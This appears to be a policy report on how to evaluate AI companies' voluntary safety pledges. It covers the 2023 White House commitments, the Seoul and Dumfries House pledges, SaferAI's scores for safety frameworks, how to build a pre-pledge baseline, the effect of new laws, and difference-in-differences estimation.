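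### Why putting a practice in writing can matter

A written promise makes a practice more expensive to drop. Suppose a lab could earn an extra $5 million by skipping outside tests on its next model, but would lose $2 million in business from customers who leave. The lab would skip the tests. If it had promised in writing to run them, skipping might cost another $4 million in bad press, fines and trouble with its own staff. The total cost would then be $6 million, so the lab would run the tests.

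In this example, the promise changes what the lab does only if skipping the tests would earn it between $2 million and $6 million. If skipping earned $1 million, the lab would run the tests even without a promise, and if it earned $50 million, the lab would skip them despite the promise. An evaluator who finds that a company has newly put a practice in writing should therefore ask how tempting dropping the practice is likely to become, and how much the company would suffer if it did.

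Breaking a promise can become more expensive after a company has made it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines makes firm promises harder to abandon, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may".

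Written promises also let outsiders see when a company changes its mind. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. In August, the final version dropped the commitment to outside testing, weakened the promise about law enforcement to "may notify", and left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Between the two versions, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft thresholds. Without the draft, nobody outside xAI could have noticed these changes. But the draft did not stop xAI from making them, so the company was evidently willing to accept whatever embarrassment resulted.

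### How the White House changed the scope

The scope of a promise can determine whether it applies to a company at all. The July 2023 promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they covered none of the models the companies had released when they signed. The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. CNAS (2023), a think tank, pointed out that this excluded any model no more capable than GPT-4. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine likewise concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments applied only to the next generation of models.

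In September, the White House text for the next group of companies counted from a different point. It covered models more powerful than the best one the company itself had produced. Suppose we could measure overall ability on a single scale, with the industry's best model at 100:

| Company's best model so far | New model | Covered in July? | Covered in September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | Yes | Yes |
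| 60 | 80 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 95 | No | No |

The change in wording made no difference to the leading company, but it mattered a lot to companies further behind. IBM and Adobe joined in September. Under the July wording, a company that never built an industry-leading model could have signed without having to test anything.

The July text is also unclear about what "current" means. If it means as of July 2023, the promises now cover almost every large new model, since most of them are better than GPT-4 was then. If the frontier moves with each new release, the promises cover only models that set a new record, and they would never apply to a company that always comes second. The text lists models by name, which makes the first reading more natural. An evaluator should still apply both readings and check whether the verdict on the company changes.

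The September text covered more models, but its commitments were weaker in some places. Companies committed to consider biological weapons, cyberattacks and other risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualification that the July text lacked. The September text also made red-teaming and information sharing subject to the companies' contractual obligations. A company partly chooses its own contracts, so an evaluator would want to know whether any of them prevented the company from testing a model or sharing its findings.

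### Who decides whether a promise applies

The most demanding promise in the 2024 Seoul commitments is in their fourth paragraph, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply safeguards that keep its risks below certain thresholds. To keep this promise, a company might have to abandon a model that had cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

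But before the promise requires anyone to stop, someone has to answer several questions, and the company answers all of them.

| Question | Who decides | Outside check in the Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is intolerable? | The company | Input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate" |
| Has the model reached that level? | The company | It "should be possible to assess" this |
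| Would safeguards bring the risk back down? | The company | Results from outside evaluators, "as appropriate" |
| Is there no way to make the model safe enough? | The company | None specified |
| Can the company change its approach? | The company | It must publish the change and its reasons |

Suppose a lab promises not to release a model if it judges that the model would give an untrained person a substantial chance of making a biological weapon. The test results are ambiguous, but the lab's managers decide that new safeguards keep the risk just below that threshold, and they release the model. An outside biologist who saw the same results might put the risk just above it. The managers could be wrong and still have kept the promise as written, because it depends on their own assessment.

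The companies accepted some limits on this freedom. They agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations, which would let outsiders notice if a model later caused one. They also agreed to be publicly transparent about how they carried all this out, except where revealing sensitive commercial information would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company would presumably make that judgment too. Since the text defines frontier AI as matching or exceeding the most advanced models, a lab slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of its models count.

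The promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit is much easier to check, because anyone can look for the document and its date. Twenty companies had eventually joined the Seoul commitments, and twelve had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI were among those that had not. An evaluator could check all of this in an afternoon, but years might pass without any public evidence about the promise to stop. Compliance scorecards will therefore tend to consist of promises like the one to publish, because evaluators can tell whether companies kept them.

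### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026, King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed a set of principles in confidential talks with the participants. The foundation published them on 4 December.

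*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists the principles' ten headings. They include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design". None mentions a company, a specific action or a date. A lab that delayed its next model by six months and a lab that released it tomorrow could both say they were being prudent.

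It isn't clear who made the pledge in the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, and adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers instead to participants from these and other companies who contributed to the text.

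The foundation says it aims to frame values and limits "against which we might judge our choices", and its principles may be useful for that. They were not meant as a list of duties, though, and they name no particular action whose probability an evaluator could estimate with and without the pledge. If a company or government later turns one of the principles into a specific rule, the evaluator can assess that rule. The White House accord of September 2026 is already more specific. LaCasse reports that a White House task force and the developers have agreed on deadlines for its four commitments, the first on 31 December.

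### How specific the safety frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, checked the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, if its commitment was exemplary. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

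| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall came from commitments that were missing or weaker than those another AI company had already made. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which still contained the commitment to pause. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

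Their main complaint is that vague wording makes it hard to predict what the companies will do. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds, and companies often used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" instead. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of jailbreak attempts. The best score on halting development was only 50%. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". OpenAI left all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept any remaining risks.

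These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company's practices can be better or worse than its framework describes. They also depend on judgement, since two careful readers could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Meta scored just above Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers conduct and research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A specific promise doesn't necessarily change what a company does more than a vague one. Amazon scored highest on security, at 74%, partly because its framework spent nearly three pages on details such as encryption standards and the key management service that its cloud business had been selling for years. Its security promises are easy to check, but many probably restate what it was already doing. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models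 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies without the most capable models face less pressure to carry out what they write. A company can easily make an ambitious if-then commitment if it doesn't expect to build a model that triggers it.

### The case for flexible wording

Defenders of flexible wording argue that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards will work, so a company that commits to particular ones may have to either take a useless precaution or break its promise. Fixed wording can also become outdated quickly. GPT-4 was at the frontier when the July 2023 commitments were made, and a rule tied to it would now cover many ordinary models. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers if their rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Some critics, including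 people at Anthropic, add that rigid commitments can distort how a company judges risk.

Stelling and colleagues partly agree. They think that flexible frameworks may suit companies that are still learning to manage these risks, but that the same flexibility is a problem when regulators and the public want to hold companies to what they wrote.

Defenders of vague commitments are right about thresholds and safeguards, where the science is unsettled. Even the best commitments from all twelve companies combined would score only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds. But much of the vagueness concerns governance questions that don't depend on the science, such as who can block a release or whether an outside auditor checks the company's work. The best commitments combined would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. Banks and airlines settled similar questions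 long ago. When Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025, it replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". New findings about AI seem unlikely to have required that change.

A company that doesn't specify its safeguards in advance can still commit to a firm procedure for choosing them, with a named decision-maker, a date for publishing the reasons, and a public record of any changes. The Seoul signatories promised part of this when they agreed to explain changes to their approach. Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its commitment to pause, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for changes by xAI and Google DeepMind.

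When a company's promise is vague, the evaluator should decide what would count as breaking it before looking at what the company did. Otherwise, the evaluator can too easily read the promise generously if the company behaved well and strictly if it behaved badly. Some promises are worded so that nothing would break them. If xAI says that it "may notify" law enforcement, it keeps its word whether or not it does so. The sentence might still encourage someone at xAI to notify law enforcement, but the evaluator would need evidence from inside the company to attribute that decision to the pledge.

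## What labs were already doing before they promised

The wording of a pledge is only a rough guide to what was new in it. In July 2023, several observers suspected that companies were already doing much of what the White House commitments described. A commentary from New York University's Stern School of Business described some of the commitments as "likely already being done, at least in part". The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the companies would be red-teaming their models before release anyway. A White House official told reporters that the commitments would change the status quo in some cases, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. To go beyond these impressions, an evaluator has to find out which company was doing what, for which models, and since when.

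### How to build the baseline

The evaluator first sets a cut-off date, the earliest point at which the pledge could have influenced the company. The signing date is usually too late. The first seven companies signed on 21 July 2023, but several of their leaders had visited the White House in May. In April, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, had met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies to discuss security and had urged them to consider watermarking, FedScoop reported. Anything a company was already doing in March 2023 therefore belongs in the baseline. The evaluator should mark anything the company began between April and July as doubtful, because the company may have been responding to the same White House campaign that produced the pledge.

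Next, the evaluator makes a dated inventory that records, for each promise, what the company had already done, for which models, how thoroughly, and which document from the time shows it. Later accounts are less reliable because a company that wants credit for its pledge may play down its earlier work. The inventory lists finished work and announced plans in separate columns. A blank entry means only that the company published nothing, which is common for security work.

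The inventory also shows the trend in a lab's practices. OpenAI used outside testers on its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022 and on GPT-4 later that year. A fair baseline for its next big model would therefore include outside testing.

Finally, the evaluator asks what else would have pushed the company to act. Customers may ask for test results, managers may worry about theft or bad press, and lawyers may worry about lawsuits. Several weak pressures can amount to a strong one. Suppose that over the next year a lab has a 40% chance of adopting outside testing because of its customers, a 30% chance because of security worries and a 10% chance because of possible lawsuits. If these pressures are independent, the chance that at least one of them is enough is:

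baseline = 1 − (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 62%

If the pressures acted independently, the baseline would be 62% and the pledge could add at most 38 percentage points, even though no single pressure was likely to be enough. In practice the pressures overlap, because cautious managers respond to all of them and reckless managers to none. If they overlapped completely, the baseline would be 40%, the chance that pressure from customers alone would be enough. The evaluator should report the baseline as a range from 40% to 62%.

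A lab can be sued over harm its model causes whether or not it has promised anything, so that risk belongs in the baseline. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can also treat a broken public promise as an unfair or deceptive practice. A lab takes on this second risk by making the promise, so any good behaviour the risk produces is part of the promise's effect.

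### The eight commitments of July 2023

The table applies this to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, using the categories from the previous section. The judgements differ because the companies were doing different things before they made their commitments.

| Commitment | Before 21 July 2023 | Afterwards | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | All five tested models this way. OpenAI and Anthropic had used outside experts, and Meta had used over 350 testers on Llama 2. | More tests for dangerous capabilities, with gaps at Meta and Microsoft | Restated practice at OpenAI, and largely at Anthropic; extension at the others |
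| Information sharing | Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit forum. | Frontier Model Forum in July 2023; OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute access to models in 2024 | New action, but perhaps not because of the pledge |
| Weight security | Microsoft had access controls and monitoring. Someone leaked Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023. The others published little. | Anthropic described its controls days after signing; most signatories published little | Probably existing practice put in writing; thin evidence |
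| Vulnerability reporting | Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI paid outsiders to report security flaws. Anthropic had no public scheme. | Google and Microsoft added AI products in October 2023; Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks in 2024 | Restated practice at OpenAI; extension at Google and Microsoft; new action at Anthropic |
| Provenance | Google and Microsoft had announced marks for AI images. OpenAI put a visible mark on DALL-E 2 images, and Meta had published research. Anthropic had no image generator. | The other four marked AI images more widely by February 2024 | Extension, much of it already planned |
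| Public reporting | All five published documents on their models' abilities and limits. | Similar reports on later models; an annual report from Microsoft | Mostly restated practice |
| Societal-risk research | All five published research on bias or safety. | More research, but OpenAI and Meta broke up important teams | Restated practice |
| Beneficial uses | Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Microsoft funded environmental projects, Meta worked on catalysts for storing energy, and OpenAI offered cybersecurity grants. Anthropic had published little. | A government cybersecurity contest with four of the five | Restated practice at most |

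OpenAI's red-teaming is the best-documented case of a commitment that restated existing practice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month the model finished training. It eventually worked with more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. A preliminary test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, found that GPT-4 probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own.

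The pledge asks companies to give attention to weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and other systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. OpenAI had already examined all five in a model it released four months before the pledge. The match is so close that the drafters may have worked from documents describing work like OpenAI's.

The same promise went further beyond existing practice at Microsoft. In a list of its own commitments dated 19 July, Microsoft (2023) promised to "continue" testing its AI systems before release. For the OpenAI models it offered through its cloud service, it would refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI made available. The new commitment was to have outside experts test any highly capable model Microsoft might train itself, which would require no extra work until it built one.

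Self-replication tests are a good place to look for an effect at Microsoft and Meta, because the pledge specifically includes these tests and neither company was known to run them beforehand. A year later, neither appeared to be running them, according to *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Meta told Transformer that it did test for autonomous cyber abilities, a possible precursor to self-replication. There is therefore no public sign that the pledge changed either company's self-replication testing within the first year.

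The White House commitment on vulnerability reporting is worded so that a company might meet it through existing practice. OpenAI (2023) launched its bug bounty on 11 April, offering $200 to $20,000 for reports of security flaws. It did not pay for reports of jailbreaks or other problems with what the model said. Under the White House text, companies can either reward reports of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or include AI systems in their existing bounty programmes. Because the second option is enough, OpenAI could argue that it already met the commitment.

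Transformer reported that a year after the pledge, OpenAI's bug bounty still excluded problems with its models, and the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks. OpenAI later opened a separate bounty for safety problems. It also excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private contests on particular harms, such as biological risks from ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Those models came out two years after the pledge, when OpenAI already had its own framework for biological risk. That framework is a more likely cause of the contests than the pledge.

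Weight security is the hardest commitment to classify as existing or new practice. Microsoft promised to continue its access controls, monitoring and investigation of insider threats, which suggests it was restating existing practice, but it also said it would encrypt model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that only Anthropic had publicly indicated that it had an insider-risk programme by the end of 2024. Companies published so little before and after the pledge that an evaluator cannot tell whether a company changed nothing or made large changes without disclosing them. The companies also had a reason besides the pledge to improve security. Meta had given its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights were on the open internet within about a week, which must have worried anyone with a more valuable model to protect.

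Whether companies would have reported publicly without a commitment depends on what they were reporting. Every signatory described its models' capabilities, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* attributes this to market forces. A company that sells a model has to tell people what it can do. That reason doesn't apply to unflattering test results, and Slaughter and May noted that companies were withholding some information, citing competition and safety.

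Microsoft pledged on 19 July 2023 to publish an annual transparency report, which was a specific new product, and released the first edition in May 2024. Its president, Brad Smith, had already announced the report on 25 May 2023, before the pledge but after the White House had begun pressing companies. The report therefore belongs among the doubtful items.

The companies' own statements from the time suggest that much of the work was already under way. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) described the company as "expanding" its practices, and OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to pilot and refine" its own. But a company signing a pledge at the White House wants to look both already responsible and willing to do more, so its wording does not settle the question, and the dates when its practices began are better evidence.

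The last two commitments asked for little that the companies were not already doing. They do ask companies to help citizens understand AI, and the scorers found no signatory whose published record satisfied that part. CSET's *Summer of AI Action* records that on 9 August 2023 the White House launched a contest to find and fix software flaws with AI, in partnership with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The contest fits the promise to help combat cyber threats. Since a government research agency was running it and announced it less than three weeks after the pledge, the companies had probably agreed to take part before they signed.

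### The Frontier Model Forum

The promise to establish or join a forum for safety standards is harder to judge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were probably planning the Frontier Model Forum before they signed, but their talks with the White House may have prompted that plan.

There is some evidence that the talks mattered. In its list of 19 July, Microsoft wrote that it, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI would work with the White House to "identify or establish a focused forum" on safety standards, and would report progress at the end of the year. So the four founders had agreed on a joint effort involving the government before they signed, although this wording left open whether they would create a new body. One of the four objectives in the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, also repeats the pledge's phrase about "society's greatest challenges", with the same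 examples of climate change, cancer and cyber threats.

But the companies had other reasons to organise. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the forum as a trade organisation, possibly the first true AI lobby, formed to help craft new regulations. Congress and the European Union were both considering AI laws, and companies facing possible regulation often set up a trade body whether or not they have promised anything.

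The government may also have removed a legal obstacle. Competitors risk breaking antitrust law when they coordinate on safety, and Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House's endorsement of information sharing could ease this concern. If the four companies had wanted a forum for months but their lawyers were holding it up, the White House process could have allowed them to form it.

The promise alone was not enough to produce the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta made the same promise as its founders in July 2023 but did not join until May 2024. All sixteen signatories eventually joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* accepted this consortium as a suitable forum, so a company could keep the promise without founding one.

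On this evidence, the White House talks probably affected when the Frontier Model Forum appeared and how its founders described its aims, but a similar body would probably have appeared within a year or two even without them. Messages between the four companies from before April 2023 could change that judgement in either direction. The forum had a director and a $10 million research fund by October 2023, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), but its members did not announce a formal agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities until March 2025. Even if the pledge led to the forum's creation in July 2023, the promised sharing may have begun later.

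### Announced plans and lapsed practices

An evaluator can easily set the baseline too high by treating an announced plan as existing practice. In May 2023, seven companies agreed to let attendees at the DEF CON hacking conference attack their models that August. CyberScoop's *Coming to DEF CON 31* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, but not Meta. The organisers expected several thousand people, according to Fortune (2023). When the pledge was announced on 21 July, the event was still three weeks away, but it was very likely to go ahead anyway, so the pledge deserves almost no credit for it. However, one weekend of public hacking, arranged with the White House, would not show that a company regularly had outsiders test its models.

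Microsoft's plan to mark images was less certain. In May 2023 it announced that it would attach a signed record of origin to pictures from two of its image generators, and in July it expected to finish the engineering by the end of the year. An evaluator can set a baseline by estimating how often Microsoft delivers what it announces. This is better than counting the plan as existing practice, which implies the pledge could have added nothing, or ignoring it, which credits the pledge with work already under way. If Microsoft finishes 80% of such projects on time, the chance that it would have finished by the end of 2023 without the pledge is 80%, and the pledge could have added up to 20 percentage points.

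This plan also falls in the doubtful period, since Neuberger had asked companies about watermarking in April. But Microsoft had been working on the problem for years and had co-founded the group that wrote the technical standard, so it probably needed little persuading.

Labs don't always carry out plans that sound firm. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Someone listing OpenAI's safety work two weeks later could easily have counted this as a large existing research programme. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

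A company's current practices may not last, so treating them as a permanent baseline is the opposite mistake. OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In 2024, it squeezed internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites. The two periods are not directly comparable, because the first included much work besides safety testing. Still, someone who assumed in July 2023 that OpenAI would always allow ample time for testing would have set the baseline too high.

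An evaluator can allow for this simply by assigning each practice a yearly chance of being dropped. If, for illustration, a lab has a 15% chance each year of dropping its outside tests, the chance that it still runs them after three years is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. A promise to continue could then raise that chance by up to 39 percentage points, even though the lab was already running the tests when it made the promise. The evaluator could get a rough figure for the real rate by counting how many practices in an old inventory have since disappeared, preferably at companies that never promised to keep them.

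### How new laws move the baseline

In July 2023, no US law required the companies to test a new model for dangerous abilities or publish the results. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have passed laws for the most advanced models. Once a law applies, a company deserves credit only for the part of its promise that goes beyond what the law requires. Whether the pledges helped bring about these laws is a separate question.

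California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent of outside involvement. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

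Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A lab that pledged in late 2026 to report incidents within 72 hours would be promising to do what New York was about to require.

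The European rules go further on testing and security. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Its safety chapter calls for a written framework, a report to the EU's AI Office on each model, and outside evaluators in most cases. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies.

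Companies must obey the EU AI Act whether or not they sign its voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused and has to show compliance another way. An evaluator should therefore include the Act's duties in every company's baseline. It is less clear whether the Code's specific measures belong there, because a company that had not signed might have found an easier way to satisfy the regulator.

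These laws leave the eight commitments of 2023 with very different amounts of regulatory surplus:

| Commitment | What the law now covers | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | The AI Act requires adversarial testing, and the Code adds outside evaluators | Little for large models sold in Europe |
| Information sharing | All three laws require incident reports to government | Sharing between companies |
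| Weight security | The AI Act requires protection; SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow their own practices | Little, except where a company promises a higher standard |
| Vulnerability reporting | None of the three requires rewards for reporting jailbreaks | Rewards for reporting unsafe model behaviour |
| Provenance | The AI Act and a separate California law have rules on marking AI content | Little once those rules apply |
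| Public reporting | SB 53 requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Reporting on bias and other everyday harms |
| Societal-risk research | Nothing comparable | Nearly all of it |
| Beneficial uses | Nothing comparable | Nearly all of it |

Apart from the bounties and the sharing between companies, most of the surplus is in the last two rows. Those promises are the vaguest, and they are the ones companies were most clearly keeping before they made them. A company that repeated the 2023 list today would mostly be promising to obey the law or to continue its existing practices. It might argue that some of its original promises have expired, since they were meant to last only until regulation replaced them.

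California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so publishing one there doesn't go beyond the law. But the law leaves most of the content to the company. If a lab writes that it will give outside testers a month with each model, it has promised more than the state requires, and the state can then fine it for not following its own framework. The lab can still delete the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An evaluator should therefore ask separately why the lab made the promise, why it has followed it and why it hasn't removed it, because the law explains much of the compliance but little of the other two decisions.

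Baselines can also move without any new law. In July 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no standing agreements to let a US government institute test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI made such agreements in 2024, and in 2026 the institute's successor announced expanded ones with the other three, according to Tech Policy Press. A promise to allow government testing would have committed any of the five to something new in 2023. If one of them made that promise now, an evaluator would have to look for something beyond the existing agreement, such as earlier access or a right for the government to publish its findings.

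## Comparing companies before and after a pledge

A list of a company's practices before its pledge shows where it started and roughly where it was heading. Comparing it with companies that made no pledge can improve the estimate of that direction, because they faced the same customers and news over the same period.

Suppose twenty companies build AI models, and ten of them pledge to have outsiders test each new model. The table shows the share of each group that used outside testers in the year before and the year after the pledge.

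| Group | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Others | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

A before-and-after comparison of the signatories alone gives an effect of 30 percentage points. This assumes that their share would have stayed at 40% without the pledge, which is hard to believe because the share among the other companies rose by 20 points.

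Comparing signatories with non-signatories after the pledge gives an effect of 20 points. This assumes that the two groups would have scored the same without the pledge, even though the signatories were already 10 points ahead before it.

A method called difference-in-differences uses all four figures. The evaluator subtracts the change among the others from the change among the signatories:

effect = (70 − 40) − (50 − 30) = 10 percentage points

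The signatories' head start cancels out, but we still have to assume that without the pledge they would have risen by the same 20 points as everyone else, to a baseline of 60%. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption.

The estimate fell from 30 points to 10 when the evaluator assumed that, without the pledge, the signatories' share would have grown by as many points as the others' share. But the others' share grew by two thirds, from 30% to 50%. If the signatories' share had also grown by two thirds without the pledge, it would have reached about 67%, and the pledge's effect would be just over 3 points. The evaluator can't tell from the four figures which assumption is right.

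### Selection effects, spillovers and small numbers

Difference-in-differences compares how much signers and non-signers changed, so it removes a selection effect only if that effect is constant. Suppose more careful companies are more likely to sign. If they have always scored 10 points higher, the comparison subtracts that lead. But if they were also already improving faster, their extra improvement would be mistaken for an effect of signing. Evaluators therefore check whether the two groups' scores followed parallel trends in the years before the pledge.

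Suppose that two years before the pledge, both groups stood at 30%. The others stayed there for a year while the future signatories rose to 40%. There are at least three explanations:

- The signatories were already pulling ahead by 10 points a year. They would have gained another 10 points on the others anyway, so the baseline is 70% and the pledge had no effect.
- They knew the pledge was coming and started early. The comparison should then begin a year sooner, and the effect is 20 points.
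- Something unrelated gave them a single push, and the original estimate of 10 points stands.

To choose between these explanations, the evaluator has to find out when the companies first heard about the pledge and why they started using outside testers.

Spillovers from the pledge to other companies can also distort the estimate. Suppose that 8 of the others' 20 points came from the pledge, because customers who had read about it started asking every company for outside tests. Without the pledge, the others would have risen by only 12 points. If the signatories would also have risen by 12 points, they would have reached 52%, so the pledge's effect on them was 18 points. Difference-in-differences still gives 10 points because it subtracts the others' full 20-point rise, including the 8 points the pledge caused.

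Small numbers make these problems worse. With ten companies in each group, the number using outside testers rose from four to seven among signatories and from three to five among the others. If one fewer signatory had adopted the practice, the estimate would have been zero. Even the 20-point gap after the pledge could easily be luck. Twelve of the twenty companies were using outside testers by then, and if all twenty were split at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least 20 points about 65% of the time.

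The White House commitments of 2023 had sixteen signatories, the Seoul commitments eventually had twenty, and the White House accord of 2026 had six. Counting models instead of companies would make the sample look bigger but wouldn't help much, because if one manager sets the testing policy for five models, they are closer to one observation than to five.

### What the scores of the 2023 signatories measure

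An evaluator applying difference-in-differences to the 2023 White House commitments would need scores for both signatories and non-signatories, from before and after the signing. The most detailed study covers only signatories, and only after they signed.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the White House text, for 480 scores in total. They relied on what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024 and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two team members, working separately, scored every item and agreed on 363 of the 480. The whole team discussed the others.

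The average score was 52%, according to the published summary. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
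| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Not members | 10 | 41% |

Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than other companies, but both results mostly reflect the scores of the same six large developers. These six are the forum's members, and all of them signed in July 2023. The only other company to sign that month was Inflection, which scored 37%.

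Signing early is unlikely to explain the gap. The September group signed less than eight weeks after the July group, and both had more than fifteen months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Several of the later signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, were in different businesses from OpenAI. Membership of the forum may have helped a little, since it publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep such commitments. But companies that already took safety seriously would also have been the most likely to join.

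The scores measure disclosed compliance, which can differ from actual compliance in either direction. A zero means the team found no public document good enough to earn the point. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could have fulfilled the others without disclosing it. For example, a company with excellent security that it never described publicly would get the same zero as a company with no security.

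Companies could also earn points without doing much. The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. The average among the eight companies with such models was 84%. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The team gave credit for helpful steps even when a company also did something that undermined them.

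The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 items, or about seven per company, which shows how much the scoring depended on judgement. Each item is worth 3.3 percentage points, so if all of a typical company's disagreements went in the same direction, its score would move by about 24 points, as much as the gap between the July and September groups. In practice, many of the differences would cancel out.

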